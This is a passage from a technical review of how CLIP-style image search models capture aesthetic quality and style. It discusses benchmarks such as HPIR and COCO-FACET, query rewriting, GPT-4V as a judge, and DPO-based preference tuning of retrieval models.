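The gap between the last row and the others is the best evidence that CLIP detects quality that its text scores don't fully reflect. The KonIQ-10k figure needs a caveat, because readouts from untrained networks with random weights already averaged 0.44 there, compared with 0.16 on AVA. The readouts also don't need many rated photos, since 8,000 to 16,000 of AVA's 230,000 training photos were enough to get about 95% of the improvement over an untrained network.

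The wording of a text prompt can make a large difference. Wang, Chan and Loy got their correlation of 0.70 by comparing each photo with the texts "Good photo." and "Bad photo." When they put the same adjectives into the template "A photo of [text].", the correlation fell to 0.12. They then replaced the words with adjustable vectors and trained these on human ratings while keeping CLIP's weights fixed, which raised the correlation to 0.90.

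Comparing an image with two opposite prompts works better than using one. An image's similarity to "Good photo." depends partly on whether people write "photo" beside such images at all, and subtracting its similarity to "Bad photo." cancels that part. If the score is ideal, the difference is the logarithm of how many times more often such images carry the first text than the second. Wang, Chan and Loy applied the same method to moods, using pairs such as "Happy photo." and "Sad photo." to choose between two images, and the resulting choices matched people's about 80% of the time.

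Much of this information probably comes from captions. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of personal aesthetic ratings, compares image encoders that have the same design but different training. With CLIP's training instead of training on ImageNet's category labels, the average correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.615 to 0.696 for one design and from 0.603 to 0.706 for another. CLIP was also trained on far more images, which could explain the gain. But DINOv2, which was trained on a large collection without captions, reached only 0.57 on AVA in tests by Sonthalia and colleagues, while three CLIP models reached 0.70 to 0.75.

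No single direction seems to represent "good picture". A readout fitted to AVA's beauty ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with KonIQ-10k's technical ratings, while one fitted to KonIQ-10k had a correlation of only 0.28 with AVA's ratings. A sharp photo can be dull, so anyone adding a quality score to a search engine has to choose which kind of quality to score.

OpenAI's developers were already using such readouts in 2022. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, which introduced the image generator DALL-E 2, describes a linear model, fitted to CLIP embeddings and AVA ratings, that scores images for aesthetic quality. A second linear model, trained on 15,000 human comparisons, predicts which of two generated images people would prefer.

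Models can also miss plain facts about a picture. Li, Gao and Du (2025), in *Highlighting What Matters*, built COCO-FACET, a test with 9,112 queries about single attributes such as the weather or the number of people. Each query comes with one correct image and 99 images that lack the attribute. CLIP ranked the correct image first for 91.5% of queries about animals but only 4.5% of queries about the time of day, where guessing would give 1%. The researchers suggest this is because captions rarely mention something as obvious as daylight.

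They also tested newer embedding models built on multimodal language models, which power chat systems that accept images. These models have billions of parameters and did better overall, but the best still ranked the right image first for fewer than 9% of the time-of-day queries. One advantage is that they can encode an image together with a question about it. When the team added a question about the time of day to every image, one such model, VLM2Vec, placed the correct image among the first five for 82.4% of these queries, up from 12.9%. It ranked the correct image first for only 18.4%, up from 5.5%. So the network could distinguish day from night reasonably well, but its general-purpose embedding gave the difference little weight. COCO-FACET has no queries about beauty, and nobody has shown that a question such as "How attractive is this photo?" would help as much. The method also requires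 embedding every image again for each new question, unless the search engine uses an approximation.

Li, Gao and Du also examined failures by CLIP and VLM2Vec and found that images with a similar but wrong object as the main subject often outranked images with the right object in the background. They looked at examples and didn't measure how often this happens. They suspect that simple pictures with few prominent elements rank higher, which in the grey sofa example would favour a lone sofa on white over a furnished room.

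### Wishes that the user leaves out

If a user types only "sofa", even a model that used every detail in its embeddings would have to guess what else they want. *Seeing Through Words* (Lu, Jenni and colleagues, 2026) points out that real queries often have just one or two words. Many different images then get almost the same score. People also want different things from the same query. An art student may look for a striking picture, while a shopper may prefer a popular product.

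Lu's team tried to fill in the missing part of the query. They used a captioning model to describe 2.4 million Flickr photos and an aesthetic predictor to score them, then divided the scores into low, medium and high. Next, they trained a small language model to complete short queries in the style of the descriptions of photos at a chosen level. They tested it by searching for 80 everyday objects and scoring the top result for each. For comparison, they also took the ten best matches for the plain query and chose the one the predictor scored highest.

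| Search method | Aesthetic score | Relevance score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain query | 4.74 | 0.350 |
| Plain query, most attractive of the top ten | 5.31 | 0.341 |
| Completed query | 5.24 | 0.387 |

Lu and colleagues argue that re-ranking makes results more beautiful but less relevant, while completing the query improves both. However, they measure relevance as the similarity between an image and a machine-written description of that image, which doesn't directly show whether the result fits what the user typed. The aesthetic scores come from the same predictor that supplied the training labels, and no people judged the results.

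The completions also show that a guess about quality can easily become a guess about content. For a chair, the low-quality completion was "a chair with wires on it" and the high-quality one was "a chair on a stage in a field". The completion for an attractive cell phone put the phone on a tripod in front of a waterfall in Yellowstone. The pictures may well be prettier, but they would be no more useful to someone who wanted to see what a phone looks like.

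### A benchmark for attractive search results

Standard retrieval tests can't measure any of this, so *Aligning Vision Models with Human Aesthetics in Retrieval* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test called Human Preference of Image Retrieval (HPIR). It has 150 queries, which a language model wrote to match the topics users search for. For each query, the team collected ten images from several search engines and divided them into two groups of five. Human labellers decided which group matched the query more accurately and which looked better, with 30 judgments per comparison.

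The majority's choice becomes the correct answer. Each answer also has a confidence score, which depends on how many of the 30 labellers agreed with it:

$$w = \frac{2 \times \text{number in the majority}}{30} - 1$$

If 24 people prefer group A and 6 prefer group B, the confidence is 2 × 24/30 − 1 = 0.6. A unanimous vote gives 1 and an even split gives 0. A model's score is the total confidence of the questions it answered correctly, divided by the total confidence of all the questions. With one question at 0.6 and another at 0.2, a model that got only the first right would score 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%.

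To test CLIP, Zhang's team averaged the similarity between the query and the five images in each group, and counted the group with the higher average as CLIP's choice. Random choices would score about 50%.

| Model | Accuracy | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 68.1% | 62.1% |
| CLIP design trained on DataComp-1B | 71.8% | 62.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues' own model, before tuning for aesthetics | 66.2% | 59.4% |
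| LAION aesthetic predictor alone | not meaningful | 63.3% |
| CLIP plus the LAION aesthetic predictor | 72.6% | 68.0% |

The matching models agree with people on beauty somewhat more often than chance, though they weren't trained to judge it. Captions may carry some information about quality, and there may also be a halo effect, where labellers find a group of images more attractive partly because it fits the query. Adding the aesthetic predictor to CLIP also raised the result for accuracy, which suggests that judgments of beauty and accuracy aren't fully separate. The combined result is probably slightly too high, because the team chose the predictor and its weight by testing options on this benchmark.

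With only 150 queries, small differences between models mean little. A result of 62% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way if all questions count equally, and unequal weights widen it. CLIP is probably better than chance at predicting people's aesthetic choices, but its 0.6-point gap to the DataComp model is well within the margin of error.

Many of the correct answers are also uncertain. Most confidence scores lie between 0 and 0.5, so a typical majority had no more than about 22 of the 30 votes. If all 30 labellers had tossed coins, a split of 18 to 12 or wider would have occurred about 36% of the time. The confidence weights reduce the influence of such questions, but they don't add questions to the test. The close votes also suggest the two groups usually looked about equally good, so HPIR is a poor guide to how often a search returns something plainly ugly.

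One of the team's experiments hints that image quality can affect a match score indirectly. Repeating the query several times, without adding any information, raised their own model's aesthetic result from 59.4% to 65.7%. They suspect that better images on the web tend to have longer captions, so a longer query matches them more closely. The difference is small for a test of this size, but the ideal score would reproduce this sort of accidental link between caption length and image quality.

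### Can a model replace the human judges?

Thirty judgments per question are expensive, so Zhang's team also used GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-capable model from 2023, as a judge. They put the two groups into one picture as two rows and asked which row was better. GPT-4V tended to choose the first row when the groups were similar, so the team asked again with the rows swapped and accepted a verdict only if the same group won both times. They checked the method on HPIR and had five human experts answer the same questions.

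| Judge and question | Agreement, all verdicts | Agreement, consistent verdicts only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, accuracy | 72.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4V, aesthetics | 64.5% | 86.7% |
| Human experts, accuracy | 85.5% | 87.8% |
| Human experts, aesthetics | 82.5% | 85.0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the right-hand column that GPT-4V's judgment is comparable to people's. But this column leaves out every question on which the judge changed its answer when the rows were swapped. Most of those questions were hard to decide, so the remaining ones are easier. GPT-4V also seems to have skipped far more of the hard questions than the experts did.

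A rough calculation shows how many more. When a judge picks a different group after the swap, exactly one of the two answers matches the majority, so these questions contribute an agreement of 50%. Suppose that the middle column averages over both orders, and let $c$ be the share of questions with consistent verdicts, weighted by confidence. For GPT-4V on aesthetics,

$$0.867\,c + 0.5\,(1-c) = 0.645$$

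which gives $c$ ≈ 0.39. For the experts, the same calculation gives 0.93. On these assumptions, GPT-4V matched the experts on the clearest 40% or so of the benchmark and had no stable opinion on the rest, while the experts answered nearly all of it. The team also chose the wording of GPT-4V's instructions by comparing versions on the same 150 queries, which may have raised its results slightly.

GPT-4V can still be useful for comparing whole search systems if inconsistent verdicts count as ties. In one such comparison of aesthetics between two versions of the team's search model, GPT-4V gave the newer version 52 wins, 66 ties and 32 losses, while human labellers gave it 55, 57 and 38. These similar totals support using GPT-4V to estimate an average difference, though they don't prove that it agreed with the labellers on individual queries.

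*WeGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, reports that open-source vision-language models used as judges still couldn't reliably detect minor deformations when they compared pairs of images. When asked for open-ended criticism, the models became too critical and sometimes described faults that weren't there, and these errors accumulated in the final score.

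## Can a search model be trained to prefer attractive images?

Commercial search engines use more than a match score to choose results. A fast model first finds images that match the query, and other models then filter or reorder them. *ELIP* (2025), a paper on image search, explains that the first stage must be fast because it ranks the whole collection. The second stage, the re-ranker, rescores only the top candidates, so it can use a more powerful model that needs more computation.

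A re-ranker that scores beauty could lift a styled living room above the grey catalogue sofa, but only if the first stage returns both. If it returns a hundred catalogue photos, the re-ranker can only pick the most attractive one. Lu and colleagues found that, for plain queries, choosing the most attractive of the top two results instead of the first raised the average aesthetic score from 4.74 to 4.95, and choosing from the top five raised it to 5.20.

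Zhang and colleagues, a team that included Microsoft researchers, say that each of these extra stages delays the results, adds its own model's biases, and needs engineers to maintain, debug and test it. They also argue that existing aesthetic models judge mostly low-level features such as saturation and do poorly when beauty depends on style or cultural knowledge. They therefore tried to get attractive results from the first stage by rewriting the query and by tuning the search model.

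### Rewriting the query

Rewriting queries leaves the search model unchanged. The team asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, to turn each query into a description of about 50 words. In the instruction they preferred, they asked for a list of objects, visual details and elements of style, with the most important first. "An IG style pic of sofa" became a list that began "Sleek modern sofa with clean lines, minimalist design, and neutral color palette". The rewritten query names the features that people associate with Instagram, so the search model doesn't have to infer them from "IG".

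The team tested several instructions on HPIR, their benchmark of human judgments, and in real searches judged by GPT-4V. They also ran two controls, one that repeated the original query and one in which the language model restated it in different ways without adding details. The LAION column shows the average score that LAION's aesthetic predictor gave the top five results, and the last column compares the beauty of the results with that of the original query's results.

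| Query | HPIR accuracy | HPIR aesthetics | LAION score | Wins / ties / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.2% | 59.4% | 4.80 | – |
| Repeated | 68.0% | 65.7% | 4.95 | 24 / 112 / 14 |
| Restated | 68.3% | 67.9% | 4.99 | 29 / 105 / 16 |
| Visual details added | 65.3% | 68.2% | 5.07 | 44 / 86 / 20 |
| Keywords with descriptions | 69.2% | 69.9% | 5.01 | 30 / 103 / 17 |
| List of details | 69.0% | 72.4% | 5.08 | 38 / 94 / 18 |

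The list of details raised the HPIR aesthetics result by 13.1 points, and repetition alone raised it by 6.3, or 48% as much. Repetition's gain in the LAION score was 54% of the list's. In GPT-4V's verdicts, repetition had 10 more wins than losses, while the list had 20 more. Two other automatic quality scores don't fit this pattern. Repetition barely improved one and improved the other slightly more than the list did.

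Repeating a query adds no information about what the user wants. So if the measured gains are real, roughly half of the improvement doesn't depend on the language model supplying information about beauty or Instagram. It could come from the accidental link between long captions and good images. The other half may come from the added details, but the 6.7-point gap on HPIR is too small to confirm this with only 150 queries.

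The restated queries are an imperfect control. The restated version of "Nice daily street" added no new objects, but it added praise, including the phrases "vibrant and inviting" and "beautiful and serene". A better control would be an equally long description of a dull street.

Lu's team ran a similar test with their query-completing model, training it on randomly assigned quality labels as a control. The control's completions scored between 4.76 and 4.91, barely above the 4.74 for plain queries. With real labels, completions in the low-quality style lowered the score to 4.46, and those in the high-quality style raised it to 5.27. So in this experiment the content of the added words mattered far more than their number. However, the completions were much shorter than Zhang's 50 words, and the same predictor supplied the real labels and scored the results.

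Special training isn't always necessary. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, scored 5.06 on the same photos without it. On MS-COCO photos, GPT-4o scored 5.05, about the same as the specially trained model's 5.02 and higher than the 4.82 for plain queries. Rewriting queries also helps when combined with re-ranking. Choosing the most attractive of ten results gave 5.52 with GPT-4o's completions and 5.53 with the trained model's, compared with 5.31 for plain queries.

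Rewriting a query can clarify its meaning as well as bring up more attractive images. Zhang and colleagues found that their search model could confuse a room in the style of an abstract painting with a room that had abstract paintings in it, and a longer description removed the confusion. But the language model also adds details the user didn't mention. Its list for "Nice daily street" included street vendors selling fresh produce, bicycles and outdoor cafés. A search engine could show users the rewritten query and let them correct it, as Lu and colleagues suggest.

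Each search would still have to wait for a language model, which brings back some of the delay that Zhang's team wanted to remove. Their second remedy trains the search model to respond to the plain query as it would to a rewritten one.

### Learning from comparisons

Preference tuning starts from comparisons, each of which records that for query $q$, image $y_w$ (the winner) is better than image $y_l$ (the loser). The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians published in 1952, turns such comparisons into scores. It assumes that every image has a hidden score $r$, called its reward, and that the chance of one image beating another depends only on the difference:

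$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w} + e^{r_l}} = \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the styled living room has a reward of 2 and the catalogue sofa a reward of 1, people should choose the living room $\sigma(1)$ = 73% of the time. The other 27% of choices count as chance, even if they come from people who consistently like plain catalogue photos.

Developers of chatbots often use such comparisons in two steps. They train a reward model to predict the scores, and then tune the chatbot to earn high rewards without straying too far from its original version, the reference model. If $\pi(y \mid q)$ is the probability that a model gives output $y$ for input $q$, the tuning maximises

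$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times \text{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. Mathematicians can write down the best possible solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)\, e^{r(q,y)/\beta}}{Z(q)}$$

The ideal model starts from the reference probabilities and boosts each output according to its reward. $Z(q)$ just makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we solve this equation for the reward, we get

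$$r(q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid q)} + \beta \log Z(q)$$

The last term is the same for every output, so it disappears when we subtract the loser's reward from the winner's. Putting that difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss for each comparison:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid q)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid q)}\right)$$

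This is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023. It trains the model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. It also avoids reinforcement learning, which is often slow and unstable, as Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues (2024) note in *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization*.

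### Adapting the loss to image search

A search model gives match scores instead of probabilities, so Zhang's team had to define a probability. They divided the cosine similarity between an image and the query by the sum of the similarities of all images in the collection. Computing that sum for millions of images at every training step would be very slow, but the loss doesn't need it. The winner and the loser share the same sum, so it cancels. If $c_\theta$ and $c_{\text{ref}}$ are the similarities from the tuned and original models, the loss becomes

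$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{c_\theta(y_w)}{c_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{c_\theta(y_l)}{c_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Suppose that for the query "sofa", the original model gives the catalogue photo a similarity of 0.30 and the styled room 0.28, and that the room is the winner of the training pair. At the start, the two models are identical, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Training then changes the similarities to 0.27 for the catalogue photo and 0.31 for the room. With the team's $\beta$ of 0.05, the number inside $\sigma$ is now

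$$0.05 \times \left[\log\frac{0.31}{0.28} - \log\frac{0.27}{0.30}\right] = 0.05 \times (0.102 + 0.105) \approx 0.010$$

and the loss is 0.688. The room now ranks first, although the loss has fallen by less than 1%.

DPO multiplies each pair's update by a factor that starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns the pair, which keeps the model from moving too far from the reference model. In this example, the factor only shrinks to 0.497, so DPO continues to update the model on this pair almost as strongly as before.

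Afzali and colleagues also adapted DPO to CLIP, defining the probabilities with the exponentials and temperature of the contrastive loss. The number inside $\sigma$ is then the change in the similarity gap, multiplied by $\beta$ and divided by the temperature. For the same pair, with a temperature of 0.01 and their $\beta$ of 1, it would be 0.06 / 0.01 = 6. The factor would fall to 0.0025, so the pair would have almost no further effect on the model.

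In Zhang's version, the reference model does little to restrain training. The small $\beta$ keeps each push weak, and the team added the ordinary contrastive loss on image-text pairs so the model wouldn't forget how to match them. The contrastive loss isn't always enough. When the team combined it with a simpler preference loss that had no reference model, results peaked after about 100 of 650 training steps, and retrieval ability then fell rapidly.

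### Eight million comparisons without human judges

For training data, the team had GPT-3.5-turbo write 80,000 queries on the same mix of topics as real users' searches, which avoided using anyone's private queries. They rewrote each query with the list instruction and used the new version to fetch 400 images from a 75-million-image subset of DataComp-1B. LAION's aesthetic predictor, which the team chose as the re-ranker, then scored the results, so the tuned model can inherit that predictor's biases.

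Neighbouring results are often similar, so the team took every tenth image until they had 25. They arranged these in a five-by-five grid, with the results from positions 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41 in the first row, the next five in the second, and so on. They then sorted each row by the re-ranker's score.

For any two images in the same row, the one with the higher re-ranker score is preferred. For any two in the same column, the image from the higher row is preferred because it matched the rewritten query more closely. Five images form ten pairs, so five rows and five columns yield 100 comparisons per query, or 8 million in total. Training uses these comparisons with the original query, so the model learns to rank images for "sofa" roughly as it would have ranked them for the longer description.

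No person judged any of these pairs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a company could bring in human feedback by adding information such as click rates.

Tuning took about 650 steps, or roughly one pass through the queries, on four graphics processors. The team had used 256 older processors to train their own search model from scratch.

### Results after tuning

The team tuned three models: OpenAI's CLIP, a model of the same design trained on DataComp-1B, and their own. The table gives the results before and after tuning. The MS-COCO and Flickr30K rows show how often each model ranked the right photo first for a human-written caption.

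| Measure | CLIP | DataComp model | Zhang and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPIR aesthetics | 62.1% → 71.7% | 62.7% → 71.9% | 59.4% → 67.6% |
| HPIR accuracy | 68.1% → 73.1% | 71.8% → 74.4% | 66.2% → 71.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% → 79.4% | 79.2% → 81.7% | 82.1% → 82.2% |
| MS-COCO | 37.8% → 38.1% | 45.7% → 45.1% | 40.2% → 40.2% |
| Flickr30K | 68.7% → 67.2% | 73.4% → 72.2% | 66.5% → 66.4% |

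After tuning, all three models matched people's aesthetic choices 8 to 10 points more often, and their ability to find the right photo hardly changed. The researchers' own model gained 8.2 points from tuning and 13.1 from rewriting the query, so tuning gave nearly two thirds of the benefit without using a language model at search time.

The ImageNet gains probably have little to do with preferences. The ordinary contrastive part of the training used the same data that the team's own model had already been trained on, including 14 million images from a larger version of ImageNet. This gave CLIP and the DataComp model extra training on images similar to ImageNet's, but the team's model had already been trained on those images.

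The HPIR gains are less certain than they look in the table. The team used the benchmark to compare instructions for rewriting, aesthetic predictors, loss functions and grid shapes, so the final method is partly fitted to its 150 queries. The three gains are also not independent, because the models were trained on the same comparisons and tested on the same questions. Untuned CLIP reached 68.0% when the LAION predictor's score was added to its match score. The tuned CLIP's 3.7-point lead over that much simpler system is well within the margin of error.

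Another experiment helps identify where the improvement came from. The team trained their own model with about the same number of pairs per query but changed the shape of the grid:

| Comparisons used | HPIR accuracy | HPIR aesthetics |
|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 66.2% | 59.4% |
| Closeness to the rewritten query only | 72.1% | 66.5% |
| Re-ranker score only | 68.1% | 67.5% |
| Both | 71.7% | 67.6% |

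Comparisons based only on closeness to the rewritten query gave 7.1 points of the 8.2-point gain, so the aesthetic predictor wasn't needed for most of it, although it could produce a similar gain by itself. This makes it more important to know why rewriting works. If half of its benefit comes from longer queries, the tuned model may have learned partly to favour the kind of image that has a long caption. Tuning a model on the search results for repeated queries would test this.

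The team also found that randomly changing the colours of training images lowered the aesthetics result from 67.6% to 64.7%. Developers commonly use this technique so that models recognise a sofa in any light. The difference is small for this benchmark, but a drop makes sense, because a model that learns to ignore colour changes will be less able to favour pictures with good colour.

### Comparisons with complete search systems

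In HPIR, a model only chooses between two fixed groups of images. To test actual searches, the team ran 150 queries through pairs of systems and had GPT-4V compare the top five results. Their tuned model searched 15 million DataComp images in the first three comparisons and 8 million internal images in the rest. It used rewritten queries when compared with Bing and Getty, the stock-photo agency. Each entry gives the tuned model's wins, ties and losses.

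| Opponent | Aesthetics | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same model before tuning | 52 / 66 / 32 | 54 / 54 / 42 |
| CLIP | 62 / 54 / 34 | 71 / 40 / 39 |
| DataComp model | 53 / 48 / 49 | 62 / 42 / 46 |
| Same model before tuning, plus re-ranker | 43 / 62 / 45 | 55 / 47 / 48 |
| Bing image search | 38 / 48 / 64 | 34 / 34 / 82 |
| Getty search | 34 / 60 / 56 | 46 / 48 / 56 |
| Getty search, human judges | 38 / 54 / 58 | 58 / 37 / 55 |

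The most useful comparison for engineers is between the tuned model alone and the untuned model with a re-ranker. Searching the same images, the tuned model did about as well in one stage as the untuned model did in two. This supports the claim that tuning could replace a re-ranker, at least a simple one, and save time on each search.

On aesthetics, human labellers gave the tuned model 55 wins and 38 losses against its untuned version. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven among the 93 decided cases would occur about one time in ten. This result is encouraging but weaker than the gain on HPIR might suggest. The near tie with the DataComp model is also disappointing, because the tuned model had beaten it by 4.9 points on HPIR.

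Zhang and colleagues report these comparisons in their main text as "win-and-similar" rates, which count ties as successes. The preprint misprints the numerator of the formula as wins plus losses. It should be wins plus ties:

$$\frac{\text{wins} + \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{ties} + \text{losses}}$$

Against Bing on aesthetics, this gives (38 + 48) / 150 = 57.3%, which matches the reported figure, while the misprinted version would give 68%. Bing won more often in this comparison, although 57.3% is easy to misread as a narrow victory for the tuned model. Bing's own win-and-similar rate is (64 + 48) / 150 = 74.7%, and without the ties, the tuned model won only 37% of the time.

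The comparisons with Bing and Getty test the image collection and the search model together, so the tuned model's losses don't show that it is worse at ranking. Bing searches the whole web, and Getty sells professional photographs, so both have more good pictures to choose from than a collection of 8 million images.

### Does the method work for other values?

Zhang and colleagues say that web-trained models can get beauty, style and responsibility wrong, but they work only on beauty. They argue that their method should extend easily to the others because beauty is one of the most subjective human preferences. Their benchmark doesn't measure style or responsibility, so the results can't confirm this.

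Another problem with the argument is that subjectivity isn't the only major obstacle. The method depends just as much on having a model that can score thousands of candidate images. LAION's predictor could already do this for beauty, but someone who wanted to tune a search model for respectful depictions of a group would first need a scorer that recognised them. The candidates must also include both good and bad examples. DataComp excludes images that its detectors flagged as unsafe, so comparisons drawn from it would contain few harmful images for a model to learn from.

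Preference tuning only changes the order of the results. That is enough for ranking by beauty, which only has to put the best available sofa first, but it creates a further problem for responsibility. If every image that matches a query is harmful, one of them will still come first. A search engine needs a rule for showing no results, and comparisons between pairs of images don't provide one.

Afzali and colleagues give better evidence that preference tuning can serve other aims. Writing "cat" across a photo of a dog can make CLIP classify it as a cat. To address this known weakness, they trained CLIP to prefer the true label over the written word, with a penalty for changing its answers on clean photos. On eight datasets with misleading words added, DPO raised CLIP's average accuracy from 31.3% to 49.0%. KTO, a related method that labels single outputs as good or bad instead of comparing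 two, raised it to 51.7%. The best earlier remedy had reached 46.3%. Accuracy on clean images fell in some cases, for example from 44.6% to 40.7% with KTO on a dataset of textures.

The same team also made the strength of a preference adjustable. They trained a single linear layer on top of CLIP to swap its choices between captions about men and women, while a penalty preserved its recognition of the activity. When they applied the layer at a certain partial strength, the model chose male and female captions equally often. For the caption "an image of a police", the top ten images showed eight men and two women with the original model, and five of each with the layer at that strength. This is one query, so it doesn't establish how well the method balances search results in general.

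In both experiments, the researchers knew which answer they wanted. A model should recognize a dog as a dog regardless of any text written on it, and gender neutrality is a definite target. The results support using preference tuning wherever people can state clearly which output is better, but they don't settle whether it works for style or for contested judgments about what is offensive.

### Later methods

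Newer multimodal models can supply comparisons without a specialised scorer. In *Guiding Cross-Modal Representations with MLLM Priors via Preference Alignment*, Zhao, Luan and colleagues at Apple (2025) gathered groups of similar images and had a multimodal language model write captions that highlighted their differences. They then asked a multimodal language model whether each image matched each text, and turned its relative confidence in "yes" over "no" into a score between 0 and 1. The search model they tuned was also built from a multimodal language model.

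Their loss has no reference model. They assumed that the reference would give every candidate the same probability, in which case its terms cancel, and this saved the memory needed to run a second model. If $\alpha_w$ and $\alpha_l$ are the judge's scores for the winner and the loser, and $c_w$ and $c_l$ are the search model's similarities, the loss for one pair is

$$L = -(\alpha_w - \alpha_l) \log \sigma\big(\beta\,(c_w - c_l)\big)$$

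The first factor makes clear preferences count more than close ones. A pair with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 has a weight of 0.3, while a pair with scores of 0.90 and 0.89 has 0.01. Zhang's comparisons all count equally, including those where the re-ranker rated the two images almost equally.

Zhao's team also tested how much the ordinary contrastive loss protects a model during tuning. The first two columns show how often the right item ranked first on MS-COCO. The third column shows results on Winoground, where each question has two captions and two images that are easy to confuse. The model must choose the right image for both captions.

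| Training | Right text for an image | Right image for a text | Winoground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss only | 74.0% | 54.4% | 20.5% |
| Preference loss only | 51.9% | 52.4% | 34.7% |
| Both | 71.2% | 57.7% | 26.8% |

The preference loss alone made the model much better at fine distinctions but lowered its score by 22 points on the ordinary task of finding the right text. Adding the contrastive loss recovered most of the lost points but erased more than half of the gain on Winoground. A version trained on whole ranked lists instead of pairs did slightly better, scoring 71.9%, 58.6% and 28.2%.

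A failed experiment also suggests this. In *Zero Shot Composed Image Retrieval*, Kakarla and Bulusu Venkata (2025) tuned only CLIP's text encoder, using a similar loss without a reference model or a contrastive term. The tuned model's search results were no better than chance. Their short report attributes the failure to several other choices, including poor training pairs and the unchanged image encoder.

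All of Zhao's tests measure whether the model finds the correct image or text. The team asked the multimodal judge only about matching. One could ask it about beauty instead, but judging which of two similar pictures is more attractive is harder to do consistently, as GPT-4V's order-dependent verdicts on HPIR showed.

Re-ranking has become more capable. *Less is More* (2026), which concerns searches that combine an example image with a requested change, reports that retrieval systems still widely use re-ranking. The paper's re-ranker is a large vision-language model that checks whether each candidate shows the requested change and otherwise matches the example image. A tuned embedding model that matches a simple aesthetic re-ranker may not match a vision-language re-ranker like this.

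Re-ranking is also easier to adjust. Zhang's method changes the image encoder, so a search engine has to recompute the embeddings for its whole collection when it adopts the method and again whenever its developers change the preference. With a re-ranker, developers can change the weight given to beauty from one search to the next, or set it to zero for someone who wants a plain photo of a grey sofa.

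## How can a model be made to follow a requested style?

Someone who types "sofa in watercolour" into a search engine or image generator has stated the style they want, but they may still get a photograph of a sofa. A web-trained model learns about a style mainly from captions that mention it, and it then has to fit style and subject into one embedding.

### How often do captions describe style?

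People often ask image generators for particular styles. In *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems*, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2023) studied about 2.4 million prompts from early users of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and a related open generator. Of the 50 most frequent terms, they classed 25 as describing an image's form, such as "painting", "cinematic" and "oil", and nine as describing its subject. The boundary is loose, since they counted "lighting" as a subject, but a stricter one would probably widen the gap.

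Web captions use a different vocabulary from prompts. The same team took a million captions from LAION-400M, the predecessor of LAION-5B, and found that they contained 43% of the distinct terms in Stable Diffusion prompts and 26% of those in Midjourney prompts. These figures are only a rough sign of a mismatch, because misspellings and software settings in the prompts lower them and a larger sample of captions would raise them.

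In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) searched the captions of 12 million LAION images with high aesthetic scores for the names of 5,600 artists, media and art movements. They dropped terms with more than 100,000 matches, such as "photograph", and images that were no longer online. About 1 million images remained, so roughly one caption in twelve named a distinctive style. The missing images make this figure a little too low for the collection, but the collection probably contains more art than the web as a whole.

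In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) counted words in LAION's English captions and found that words for attributes appeared more often than words for objects. They argue that what matters is how likely a caption is to mention something when the image shows it, not how common the word is overall. For example, "white" can appear in millions of captions even if most captions for images showing something white leave it out.

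A toy model shows the effect. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, one for subject and one for style. The text "sofa" is (1, 0) and "watercolour sofa" is (0.71, 0.71). If a share $q$ of the captions on watercolour sofas mention the style, the image embedding with the highest average similarity to those captions points in the direction

$$(1-q)\,(1,\,0) + q\,(0.71,\,0.71)$$

If 90% of the captions mention watercolour, this gives (0.76, 0.65) after scaling to length 1. The query "watercolour sofa" then scores 1.00 with the painting and 0.71 with a plain photo at (1, 0). If only 10% mention it, the painting's embedding is (1.00, 0.07) and its score falls to 0.76. The painting still wins, but a lead of 0.05 is easy to lose if the sofa is small or partly hidden. (The example ignores the part of the contrastive loss that pushes wrong pairs apart.)

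Schrodi and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other properties. They trained five models and, for each one, chose a different property that every caption named. Each model's embeddings favoured the property its captions named. In a related test, they kept the images the same and added more attributes to the captions, which reduced the bias towards objects and raised accuracy.

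Digits are much simpler than paintings, and thickness isn't an artistic style. The team also found that among 98 existing models, those with less object bias weren't clearly better at recognising attributes. Models that recognised objects well tended to recognise attributes well too. Better captions may therefore help mainly by giving the model more to learn.

### How well do CLIP embeddings separate style from content?

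CLIP records a good deal of style. Somepalli's team took about 80,000 paintings by 1,119 artists from WikiArt, an online collection, and checked whether a painting's closest match by embedding was by the same artist. A large CLIP model got this right 59.4% of the time, compared with 0.09% for guessing. With a smaller architecture, CLIP got 52.2% and DINO, which learned from images without captions, got 44.0%. Some matches may come from content, since many painters return to the same subjects.

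The team then merged near-copies in their million images and fine-tuned CLIP on the result, so that pictures with the same style tag would have similar embeddings. They also trained the model to match resized, flipped and rotated copies of the same image. They didn't blur or recolour the copies, so that the model wouldn't learn to ignore style. The resulting model, CSD, found the right artist 64.6% of the time.

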